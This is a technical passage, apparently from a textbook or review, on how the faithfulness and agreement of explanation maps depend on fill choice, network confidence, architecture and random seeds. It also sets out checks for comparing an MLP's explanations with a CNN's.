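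*Missingness bias* is error caused by the hole left when part of an image is removed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most important regions of a flatworm photograph, the least important ones or random ones. In all three cases, the CNN ResNet-50 gave wrong labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which make some sense for an image full of black squares. A small vision transformer either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one for the parts that remained. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast on other images.

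*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains the transformer's advantage. A transformer receives an image as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave some out. A CNN needs a complete grid, so the researcher has to replace the missing pixels. An MLP also needs a value for every input. These studies do not show whether a CNN or an MLP handles replacement values better.

The choice of fill can affect which network appears to have the better explanations. Jia and colleagues repeated their wafer test using a blurred copy of the image instead of zeros. The table gives the Deletion AUC on 198 maps for one training run of each network.

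| Network and method | Zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Both transformers score better than both CNNs with zeros, but worse than both with blur. Jia and colleagues write that ViT-Tiny became the worst with blur, but in their figures Swin-Tiny is slightly worse. DenseNet121 and ViT-Tiny are only 0.012 apart with blur, so another run could swap them, but the large lead that ViT-Tiny had with zeros is gone.

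Jia and colleagues defend using zeros as the fill for this dataset because a zero on a wafer map means there is no wafer at that point. A blur can leave part of the defect visible. They conclude that a faithfulness ranking is specific to a particular combination of model, explanation method and fill. An average temperature would be a similarly natural fill for the climate maps, where it is also zero, but few image datasets have such an obvious choice.

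Accuracy also differed in this study, averaging about 90 per cent over the nine classes for the CNNs and 80 to 82 per cent for the transformers. Jia and colleagues repeated the zero-fill test on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, found the same order and concluded that accuracy was not a confounder. This rules out an effect of wrong predictions, but the networks' confidence on those maps could still differ and affect Deletion AUC directly.

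ROAD replaces deleted pixels with a noisy average of the surrounding ones, which makes the deletions harder to detect but may affect scattered and clustered maps differently. If a single point with a value of 1.1 is deleted from a temperature map and its neighbours lie between 1.0 and 1.2, the fill almost restores it. If a block of 20 × 20 points is deleted, the fill has to be estimated from the values at the block's edges, and a warm region in the middle is lost. Bommer and colleagues observed that important points form clusters on the CNN's maps, while importance varies from one point to the next on the MLP's. Deletion could therefore remove more information from the CNN's input even if both explanations were equally faithful. Their rescaling against a random map would not correct this, because the random map is scattered for both networks.

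*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) provides some evidence that the shape of the deleted area affects the ROAD score. Blurring a finished attribution map, or replacing each value with the largest in its neighbourhood, improved the score in most comparisons. Neither change can add information about the network, so the improvement must come from the shape of the deleted area.

### A deletion score for comparing networks

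Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a score to avoid both the confidence problem and the unfamiliar images. They call it the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) and calculate it in four steps:

1. Divide the image into 16 square patches.
2. Set one patch at a time to zero and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
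3. Add up the attribution map's values within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Bigl(\bigl\langle\textstyle\sum_{i\in p_m}\Phi_i(x_n)\bigr\rangle,\ \bigl\langle f(x_n)-f(x_n^{p_m})\bigr\rangle\Bigr),$$

where $p_m$ is patch $m$, $x_n^{p_m}$ is image $n$ without that patch, the angle brackets list the values for all patches, and $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. With only four patches, suppose the logit falls by 3, 1, 2 and 0 and the map's sums are 5, 2, 1 and 0. The map gets the first and last patches right and swaps the other two, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If the network doubled its logits, the falls would be 6, 2, 4 and 0, and the correlation would still be 0.8.

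Hesse and colleagues familiarise every network with missing patches by fine-tuning it for 30 passes through the training data, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. They choose the patch independently of the image, so its position is unrelated to the class. The mixture of intact and altered images also matches the test, which compares each of 16 altered images with the intact one. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent on intact images, and from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent on images with the most damaging patch deleted.

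Fine-tuning changes the network, so the score describes a slightly different network from the original. Hesse and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the probabilities of the correct class before and after fine-tuning. For ResNet-50, these probabilities changed by 0.049 on average, while the probabilities from ResNet-50 and the older CNN VGG-16 differed by 0.133.

The score ranked the explanation methods in almost the same order with random or blurred fills as with zeros (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96), presumably because the researchers fine-tuned with each fill. Repeating the fine-tuning with five seeds changed almost nothing. However, these tests compare explanation methods, not architectures. Fine-tuning also starts from pre-trained weights, so the five seeds do not show how much the score would vary between networks trained from scratch.

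On ResNet-50, the best general method was a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines, with a score of 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, so dropping it from a shared list would lose little on this metric. Discarding the signs in the best method's map by taking absolute values cut its score to 0.125, a much larger loss than dropping Grad-CAM would cause.

Hesse and colleagues then changed the network:

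- **Architecture:** the methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- **Depth and width:** scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. Almost all methods also scored lower on a wider ResNet-50.
- **Normalisation:** removing batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each filter during training, raised the scores of all methods. Removing the constant bias terms as well raised almost all of them further.
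- **Softmax:** explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the scores of almost all methods.

The effects of depth, normalisation, bias terms and softmax also appeared in VGG networks. Hesse and colleagues also tested two networks with built-in explanations. B-cos ResNet-50, which has layers modified so that the network's own calculation produces an explanation map, scored 0.314. BagNet-33, which classifies small windows of the image separately and averages the results, scored 0.797.

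### Accuracy against attribution quality

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that the two are negatively correlated. They present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The table lists each network's accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, and compares its attribution scores with ResNet-50's.

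| Network | Intact images | Worst patch deleted | Fall (points) | Score against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 13.2 | Much higher |
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 43.4 | 27.1 | Higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 46.3 | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias | 73.3 | 48.1 | 25.2 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1 | 49.3 | 25.8 | Higher |
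| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 38.3 | 37.6 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 54.0 | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9 | 55.9 | 22.0 | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 57.7 | 20.8 | Lower for most methods |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8 | 57.5 | 21.3 | Lower |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 64.6 | 18.2 | Lower |

Every network less accurate than ResNet-50 scores higher than it does, and every more accurate one scores lower. But each network is a different design, tested at only one accuracy. Higher accuracy itself could harm explanations, or the changes that raise accuracy, such as more layers, could also make networks harder to explain. The explanation method varies too, because the plot uses whichever method did best on each network. The plot therefore can't show how much to adjust an MLP–CNN comparison for accuracy, and the experiments that varied accuracy within one architecture found no consistent decline in faithfulness.

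Pairs with nearly equal accuracy are more informative. ResNet-50 and B-cos ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by 1.1 points. Treating their results on 50,000 test images as independent gives a 90 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 1.6 points, so these two trained networks are equivalent within a margin of 2 points. Their best scores are 0.255 and 0.314. For accuracy to explain the whole difference, the score would have to fall by about 0.053 for every point of accuracy gained, which is steep but can't be ruled out from the table.

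However, the B-cos score comes from the network's own explanation, while the ResNet-50 score comes from the best of many general methods. The networks also differ widely in accuracy on images with a missing patch, which the score depends on. With the worst patch deleted, their accuracies are 38.3 and 54.0 per cent.

Wide ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 make a better pair because the same general methods apply to both. Their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. Hesse and colleagues report that, for the same gain in accuracy, added depth lowers attribution quality more than added width, so the wide network has the better score. The versions of ResNet-50 with and without batch normalisation differ by 1.8 points in accuracy, and all methods do better on the version without it. These two pairs are reasonable evidence that design affects the score independently of accuracy, though each design is represented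 by only one trained network.

The column of falls suggests another explanation for the anticorrelation. Apart from BagNet-33, every network that scores higher than ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than it does when the worst patch disappears, and every network that scores lower loses less. An accurate network may recognise a bird from its beak, wings or feet, so losing any one of them barely lowers the logit. The order of such small falls is hard to predict.

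Such redundancy can make a sensible explanation score badly. Take two models with three inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.45x_1+0.45x_2+0.1x_3,\qquad f_2=0.9\max(x_1,x_2)+0.1x_3 .$$

The second model, $f_2$, needs only one of the first two inputs. The Shapley values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 for both models. Deleting one input at a time lowers $f_1$ by exactly these amounts, so the rank correlation between the Shapley values and the drops is 1. It lowers $f_2$ by 0, 0 and 0.1, so the correlation is −1. Shapley values are a standard explanation for both models, but the scores differ because single deletions miss evidence that another input also supplies.

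Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes that patches work independently. That assumption may also be why BagNet-33 does so well despite its small fall. BagNet-33 averages evidence from windows 33 pixels wide, which are smaller than a patch. Each window therefore overlaps at most four of the 16 patches, and evidence from patches that share no window adds up. If an MLP and a CNN differ in how much backup evidence they use, their single-deletion scores can differ because of the same assumption.

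### Whether method rankings transfer

The choice of explanation method would matter less in a comparison if the same methods did best on every network. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether they do in August 2026, using 13 methods and the same 1,000 photographs on the CNN ResNet-50 and seven transformers of various designs. Eleven of the methods run on all eight networks. The other two run only on the plain transformer ViT-B/16, because they need attention weights that the other networks don't provide in a suitable form.

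They ranked the methods by how often a map's highest point lies inside a box around the object. These rankings transferred weakly between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and random ones 0. Between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

Part of the disagreement is probably noise. The boxes are so large that a random point lands inside one about 60 per cent of the time, and on ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored 0.92 or more. With 1,000 images, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so another sample of photographs could easily swap methods with neighbouring ranks. Such swaps lower the correlation even if the true rankings agree. Noise can't explain the largest changes, such as Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2.

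Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of importance inside the object's exact outline, which is the same calculation as importance mass accuracy. ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 score almost the same with SmoothGrad (0.46 and 0.45) but far apart with Grad-CAM (0.58 and 0.27). The choice of explanation method can therefore determine whether a study reports a large difference between the architectures.

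We can't tell from the benchmark's faithfulness scores whether rankings of methods transfer between networks. All average scores on Faithfulness Correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (Friedman test, p = 0.57), so a ranking based on such scores would be mostly noise on any network.

The researchers used publicly available networks "matched by tier" rather than by accuracy, with between 9 and 88 million parameters. They explained the predicted class whether or not it was correct. They warn that the design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of network size. It can't rule out an effect of accuracy either. The benchmark is good evidence that the best method varies between networks, but not that architecture alone is the reason.

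Training can change how explanation methods rank even when the architecture stays the same. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image part of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The last two have the same architecture. On medical images, Grad-CAM ranked first overall for the transformer, while occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures the loss of confidence, ranked first for CLIP. SmoothGrad came last on the transformer but first on ResNet-50 for images of the eye. The researchers scored only correctly classified images and required an AUC of at least 0.80, but the networks could still differ in performance.

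### Checks for an MLP and a CNN

The researcher should fix the list of methods before calculating any scores. It could include Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, with the same baseline, noise level and patches on both networks. The researcher can score Grad-CAM separately on the CNN to show what the shared list leaves out. Each method should also have its own reported result, because an average would hide a case like SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2. If the CNN does better with one method and worse with another, the data do not support a general claim about which architecture is easier to explain.

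The researcher can check for an effect of confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number chosen on validation images to improve calibration. The predicted labels stay the same, so the accuracies stay matched. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 would turn the doubled network back into the original. If a difference in deletion scores shrinks after scaling both networks, confidence caused part of it. Temperature scaling corrects confidence only on average, so a score based on labels or on the ranks of logits is a useful second check.

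The effect of deleting pixels at all needs a separate control. The researcher can delete the same random pixels from every test image and record both networks' accuracies. If both start at 70 per cent, and deleting a tenth of the pixels at random lowers the MLP to 66 and the CNN to 45, then the CNN responds strongly to missing pixels wherever they are, and its deletion scores aren't comparable with the MLP's. Repeating the test with a different fill for the deleted pixels would show whether the problem is specific to the first fill.

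Fine-tuning both networks on images with holes, as Hesse and colleagues did, may solve this, but it can make the networks' accuracies differ again. It raised BagNet-33's accuracy by 4.2 points but barely changed B-cos ResNet-50's. The equivalence test therefore has to use the fine-tuned networks. Summing each map over the same patches before deleting anything would also prevent the CNN's clusters and the MLP's scattered points from producing holes of different shapes.

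As a final check, which needs only the CNN, the researcher can double its logits, then explain and score both the copy and the original with the same methods and metrics. The explanations are equally good, so any difference in score comes from the metric. For gradient maps of the logits, ROAD, Sparseness and Top-K give identical results. The Local Lipschitz Estimate doubles, unless the researcher first rescales the maps to a common range. If the random map's estimate stays the same, a skill score of 0.93 drops to 0.86. In the climate study, all the methods had robustness scores between 0.85 and 0.93 on the MLP, so doubling the logits could move a method across almost that whole range.

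## Models that make the same predictions but receive different explanations

Doubling a CNN's logits changes neither its predictions nor the reasons for them. But two separately trained networks can make the same predictions for different reasons, because they may have learned to use different pixels. Matched accuracy is a weaker condition than matched predictions, because an MLP and a CNN can be equally accurate and make different predictions.

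### Equal accuracy and equal predictions

Both networks in this invented example classify seven of ten images correctly:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| CNN | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Images 4 to 7 are the only ones that both networks classify correctly. On the other six, only one network is right, so they predict different classes. McNemar's test would find no difference in accuracy, because each network is right on three of those six.

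The MLP classifies image 1 correctly and the CNN does not, so if researchers explain each network's predicted class, the two maps show evidence for different classes. The maps could differ for that reason alone. Researchers can remove this cause by comparing maps only on images that both networks put in the same class.

Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal performance a Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which shows one crime from four perspectives, and to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it in 2001. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the set for a pool of trained models $F$ as

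$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in F:\ \mathrm{Acc}(f)\ge \mathrm{Acc}^*-\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best model in the pool and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and a best accuracy of 71 per cent, models at 67 and 71 per cent both belong to the set. Unlike an equivalence test, the definition takes the measured accuracies at face value and makes no allowance for their uncertainty.

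Models in the same Rashomon set can disagree on many inputs. Apicella and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 that were about 86 per cent accurate, and found that for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the set predicted different classes. Any single pair disagrees less often, since two networks that are each wrong on 14 per cent of the images can differ on at most 28 per cent. The figure for the set is higher because it counts every image on which any pair disagrees, and a set can contain up to 100 networks.

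### Explanation disagreement on 24 datasets

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether models that make the same predictions also get the same explanations. The main experiment used 24 tabular datasets and five types of model. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Their average accuracies ranged from 79.2 to 82.7 per cent.

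The formal definition of prediction equivalence is strict. Two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ are equivalent on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if

$$M_1(x)=M_2(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal{D}.$$

The experiment applied a looser condition, keeping each test case on which all five models predicted the same label, even though the models disagreed on other cases. These made up 68.3 per cent of cases on average. For each one, Thackshanaramana calculated every model's SHAP values and the rank correlation between the values for each pair of models. Five models form ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases. They involve only 720 distinct pairs of trained models, ten for each combination of dataset and random seed.

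The correlation was below 0.5, the threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4 per cent of the comparisons. At least one of the three most important features differed in 76.8 per cent. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, XGBoost and logistic regression rated some of the same defendants high-risk, but XGBoost's explanations for them ranked prior convictions first, while logistic regression's ranked age first.

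The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Part of this gap may come from the explanation method, because the study used an exact version of SHAP for trees and an approximate one for logistic regression. With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

A further experiment added MLPs:

| Comparison | Average correlation | Substantial disagreement |
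|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| MLP and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| MLP and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Explanations from two MLPs agree only slightly more than explanations from an MLP and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the claim that model class determines the explanation. The study did not include CNNs.

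### Problems with the theorem and the single-split test

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem stating that if the true relationship involves an interaction between features, the gap between agreement within classes and agreement between classes never disappears, however much data there is. The two main steps of the proof are that two tree-based models with equal predictions end up with equal SHAP values, and that a tree-based model and a linear model with equal predictions do not.

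The first step doesn't follow from equal labels, because SHAP values normally depend on the model's whole output function. Take two models with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5:

$$p_A=0.1+0.35x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad p_B=0.1+0.1x_1+0.35x_2 .$$

| Input | Probability from A | Probability from B | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
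| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |

Models A and B give the same label for every possible input and the same probabilities for (1, 1). But if all four inputs are equally common, the SHAP values for (1, 1) are (0.175, 0.05) for A and (0.05, 0.175) for B, so the ranking of the features is reversed. A decision tree with four leaves could represent either model.

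Alternatively, one can calculate SHAP values for the label itself, which fits the paper's definition of a model as a function that returns 0 or 1. Both models then get (0.375, 0.375). But any two models that assign the same label to every input, including a tree and a linear classifier, would also get identical SHAP values, so the second step would fail. The proof works only if SHAP values depend on the labels alone in one step and on more than the labels in the other.

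We can repair the first step by assuming that both tree-based models approach the true probabilities as the data grow. A lasting gap between trees and linear models is then plausible, because a linear model can't represent an interaction, but this argument doesn't rely on the models making equal predictions.

Even a repaired theorem would not predict a gap between an MLP and a CNN, because it excludes classes that can approximate the same functions. A large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, and so can a CNN whose filters copy the image and pass it to large fully connected layers. Any lasting difference between their explanations would have to come from the networks' limited size or from the functions that training tends to produce.

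On 20 datasets with one fixed split each, Thackshanaramana compared two XGBoost models trained with different seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000. The correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369. The paper questionably takes these results as proof that training variation explains none of the gap.

However, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless the software samples rows or columns at random. XGBoost does not do this by default, so changing the seed produces the same model. The perfect correlation most likely comes from comparing a model's explanations with themselves. The main experiment has a more useful comparison, between XGBoost and LightGBM, two different programs for boosting trees. Their explanations had an average correlation of 0.734, well above the 0.425 between XGBoost and logistic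 regression, so the class of model probably does matter, but less than the single-split test suggests.

### How much explanations vary within one architecture

Neural networks change with the random seed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small MLPs on each of three tabular datasets. For each dataset, they used the same training examples in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They kept the networks within 5 per cent of the best accuracy and compared explanations only where the predicted labels matched.

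The networks also predicted nearly equal probabilities. Their average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones, was between 0.002 and 0.021. Müller and colleagues still found very diverse explanations in most cases.

Correlated inputs are one possible reason. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the dataset. The models $f_A=2x_1$ and $f_B=2x_2$ then give identical outputs on every image in it, but their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both models fit the data equally well, so the initial weights can determine which one training produces.

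Bensmail produced this effect deliberately by giving models two copies of one signal. Over 50 runs, the models fell into five groups. The average share of importance placed on the first copy ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 98 per cent in another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs and temperature maps are often similar but rarely identical, so the same effect can occur in those images to a lesser degree.

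Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source varied, plus pools in which all three varied. They used MLPs for three tabular datasets and the CNN ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class, they measured how many top-ranked features their explanation maps shared.

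On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced this overlap the most. On the images, the sources of variation had more similar effects. Tightening the accuracy tolerance $\varepsilon$ from 3 points to 0.1 barely changed the overlap between the image maps. This is a limited test, because the CNNs' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, so a wider tolerance added few clearly worse networks.

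The study can't show whether MLPs or CNNs have more consistent explanations, because it tested them on different data, as Apicella and colleagues acknowledge. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the contrast, although they suggest it may be more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10 per cent contains about 307 values. Two random selections of 10 per cent share a tenth of their features on average, however many features there are.

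Even linear models with nearly the same accuracy can give different explanations. Bensmail trained logistic regression to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes, with 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on each of 100 data splits. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points and made the same prediction in 98.97 per cent of cases. But the lists of the 50 most important genes at the two ends of the range shared only about 34 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones.

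Bensmail also trained 100 deep networks on each split, changing only the seed. The average cosine similarity between their SHAP explanations was 0.857, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. In most splits, a few networks were about as accurate as the others but had explanations that pointed almost the opposite way. For boosted trees with random sampling switched on, the average similarity was 0.984.

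Opposite explanations may not reflect a real difference in how two networks decide. Suppose one network has logits of 0 and $x$ for the two classes, and another has −2$x$ and −$x$. The second logit exceeds the first by $x$ in both networks, so they give the same probabilities for every input. Yet the gradient of the second class's logit with respect to $x$ is +1 in the first network and −1 in the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the two logits. With more than two classes, they can subtract the average of all the logits from the one they explain.

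The choice of model can affect explanations much more than the choice of test cases. Bensmail reconstructed a published cancer study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Explaining the same model on two separate groups of 40 patients produced lists of top 50 genes with a Jaccard overlap (shared genes divided by all genes on either list) of 0.887. Explaining two refits on the same 40 patients produced an overlap of 0.108. The refits had AUCs from 0.745 to 0.883, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in performance.

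The amount of variation also depends on the explanation method, so a figure for variation between seeds applies only to the method that produced it. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the typical standard deviation of a gene's importance ranking across seeds was 9 to 11 percentile points with Integrated Gradients and 12 to 16 with DeepSHAP. Unrelated rankings would give about 28.

Some measures of agreement also depend on the number of models. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict a car's action from the objects around it. They measured agreement between feature rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For 32 graph neural networks of similar performance, W was 0.07 over all predictions and 0.14 over correct ones. Random rankings from $m$ models give an average W of $1/m$, which is 0.03 for 32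 models and 0.14 for seven. If only some of the networks were right on each scene, the rise from 0.07 to 0.14 could come from comparing fewer rankings. Averaging the correlations between pairs of rankings avoids this problem.

### Comparing differences between architectures with differences between seeds

A low correlation between an MLP's map and a CNN's map is little evidence by itself that architecture affects the explanation, because maps from two MLPs may be no more correlated. The comparison needs the average correlation, over the same images, between maps from two MLPs ($r_{MM}$), from two CNNs ($r_{CC}$), and from an MLP and a CNN ($r_{MC}$).

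Suppose each map is the sum of a part common to all networks of that architecture and an independent part that depends on the seed. Then

$$r_{MC}=\rho\,\sqrt{r_{MM}\,r_{CC}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two common parts. If MLPs correlate at 0.50 with each other and CNNs at 0.72, the square root is 0.60. An MLP–CNN correlation of 0.58 would then give a $\rho$ of 0.97, which means that the architectures produce almost the same maps apart from seed variation. A correlation of 0.30 would give 0.50, a clear sign of a difference between them.

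Applying the formula to Thackshanaramana's averages changes which classes look most alike. The raw correlation is highest between linear and tree-based models, at 0.525. After the correction, linear and tree-based models have the lowest agreement, at about 0.68, compared with 0.75 for MLPs and linear models and 0.81 for MLPs and trees. The explanations of MLPs look different from the others partly because they vary so much among themselves. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations under these assumptions and only approximate for averages of rank correlations.)

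Ten MLPs and ten CNNs give 45 MLP pairs, 45 CNN pairs, and 100 mixed pairs. These 190 pairs are not independent because each network appears in 19 of them. The uncertainty in $\rho$ therefore has to be based on the 20 networks, for example by leaving out one network at a time and recalculating $\rho$.

### Disagreement and low quality

Two maps can disagree completely and still be equally good. In the example with two identical pixels, both equal to 1, the maps of $f_A$ and $f_B$ have no important pixel in common, yet each shows exactly which pixel its own model uses. The maps are equally faithful, since deleting each map's top pixel lowers its model's output from 2 to 0, and equally complex, since they have the same Sparseness.

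Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are good either, because a method that mainly marks the edges in an image will give similar maps for an MLP and a CNN whatever the networks have learned. Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score, the average correlation between the explanations of several models that predict the same label. In the study's tests, a score above 0.7 meant an 89.2 per cent chance that another model's explanation would agree, compared with 34.1 per cent for scores below 0.5. The score predicts agreement, but it can be high when all the explanations are wrong in the same way.

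Averaging the maps of several networks can produce an explanation that fits none of them. The average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which gives both pixels equal importance although each model uses only one. Bensmail found something similar by simulating 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 models. In 43 cases, the averaged list combined genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the 100 models did. To compare explanation quality, researchers should score each network's own maps and then average the scores.

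### An MLP and a CNN that pass an accuracy test

An equivalence test does not measure how often the two networks agree. At the climate study's average accuracies of 67 and 71 per cent, an MLP and a CNN could both be right on anywhere from 38 to 67 per cent of the maps. The share of test images on which they predict the same class is easy to calculate and should be reported with the accuracy gap.

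Restricting the comparison to images that both networks label the same way ensures that both maps explain the same class, but these images are probably easier than average, so the result may not apply to the rest. The networks can also assign different probabilities to the same label, so a researcher should compare their confidence on these images too.

If the MLP and CNN maps differ by more than the variation between random seeds but score equally well on an explanation metric, the architectures probably rely on different evidence, and neither is easier to explain by that metric. The tetromino benchmark similarly found that equally successful models can have very different explanations, which doesn't by itself favour the MLP or the CNN.

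Disagreement between maps matters more to someone who uses them to learn about the data. A climate researcher may want to know which regions show signs of warming, not just which regions one network used. If maps from 50 equally accurate MLPs highlight different regions, any one map is weak evidence about the climate, even if it describes its network perfectly.
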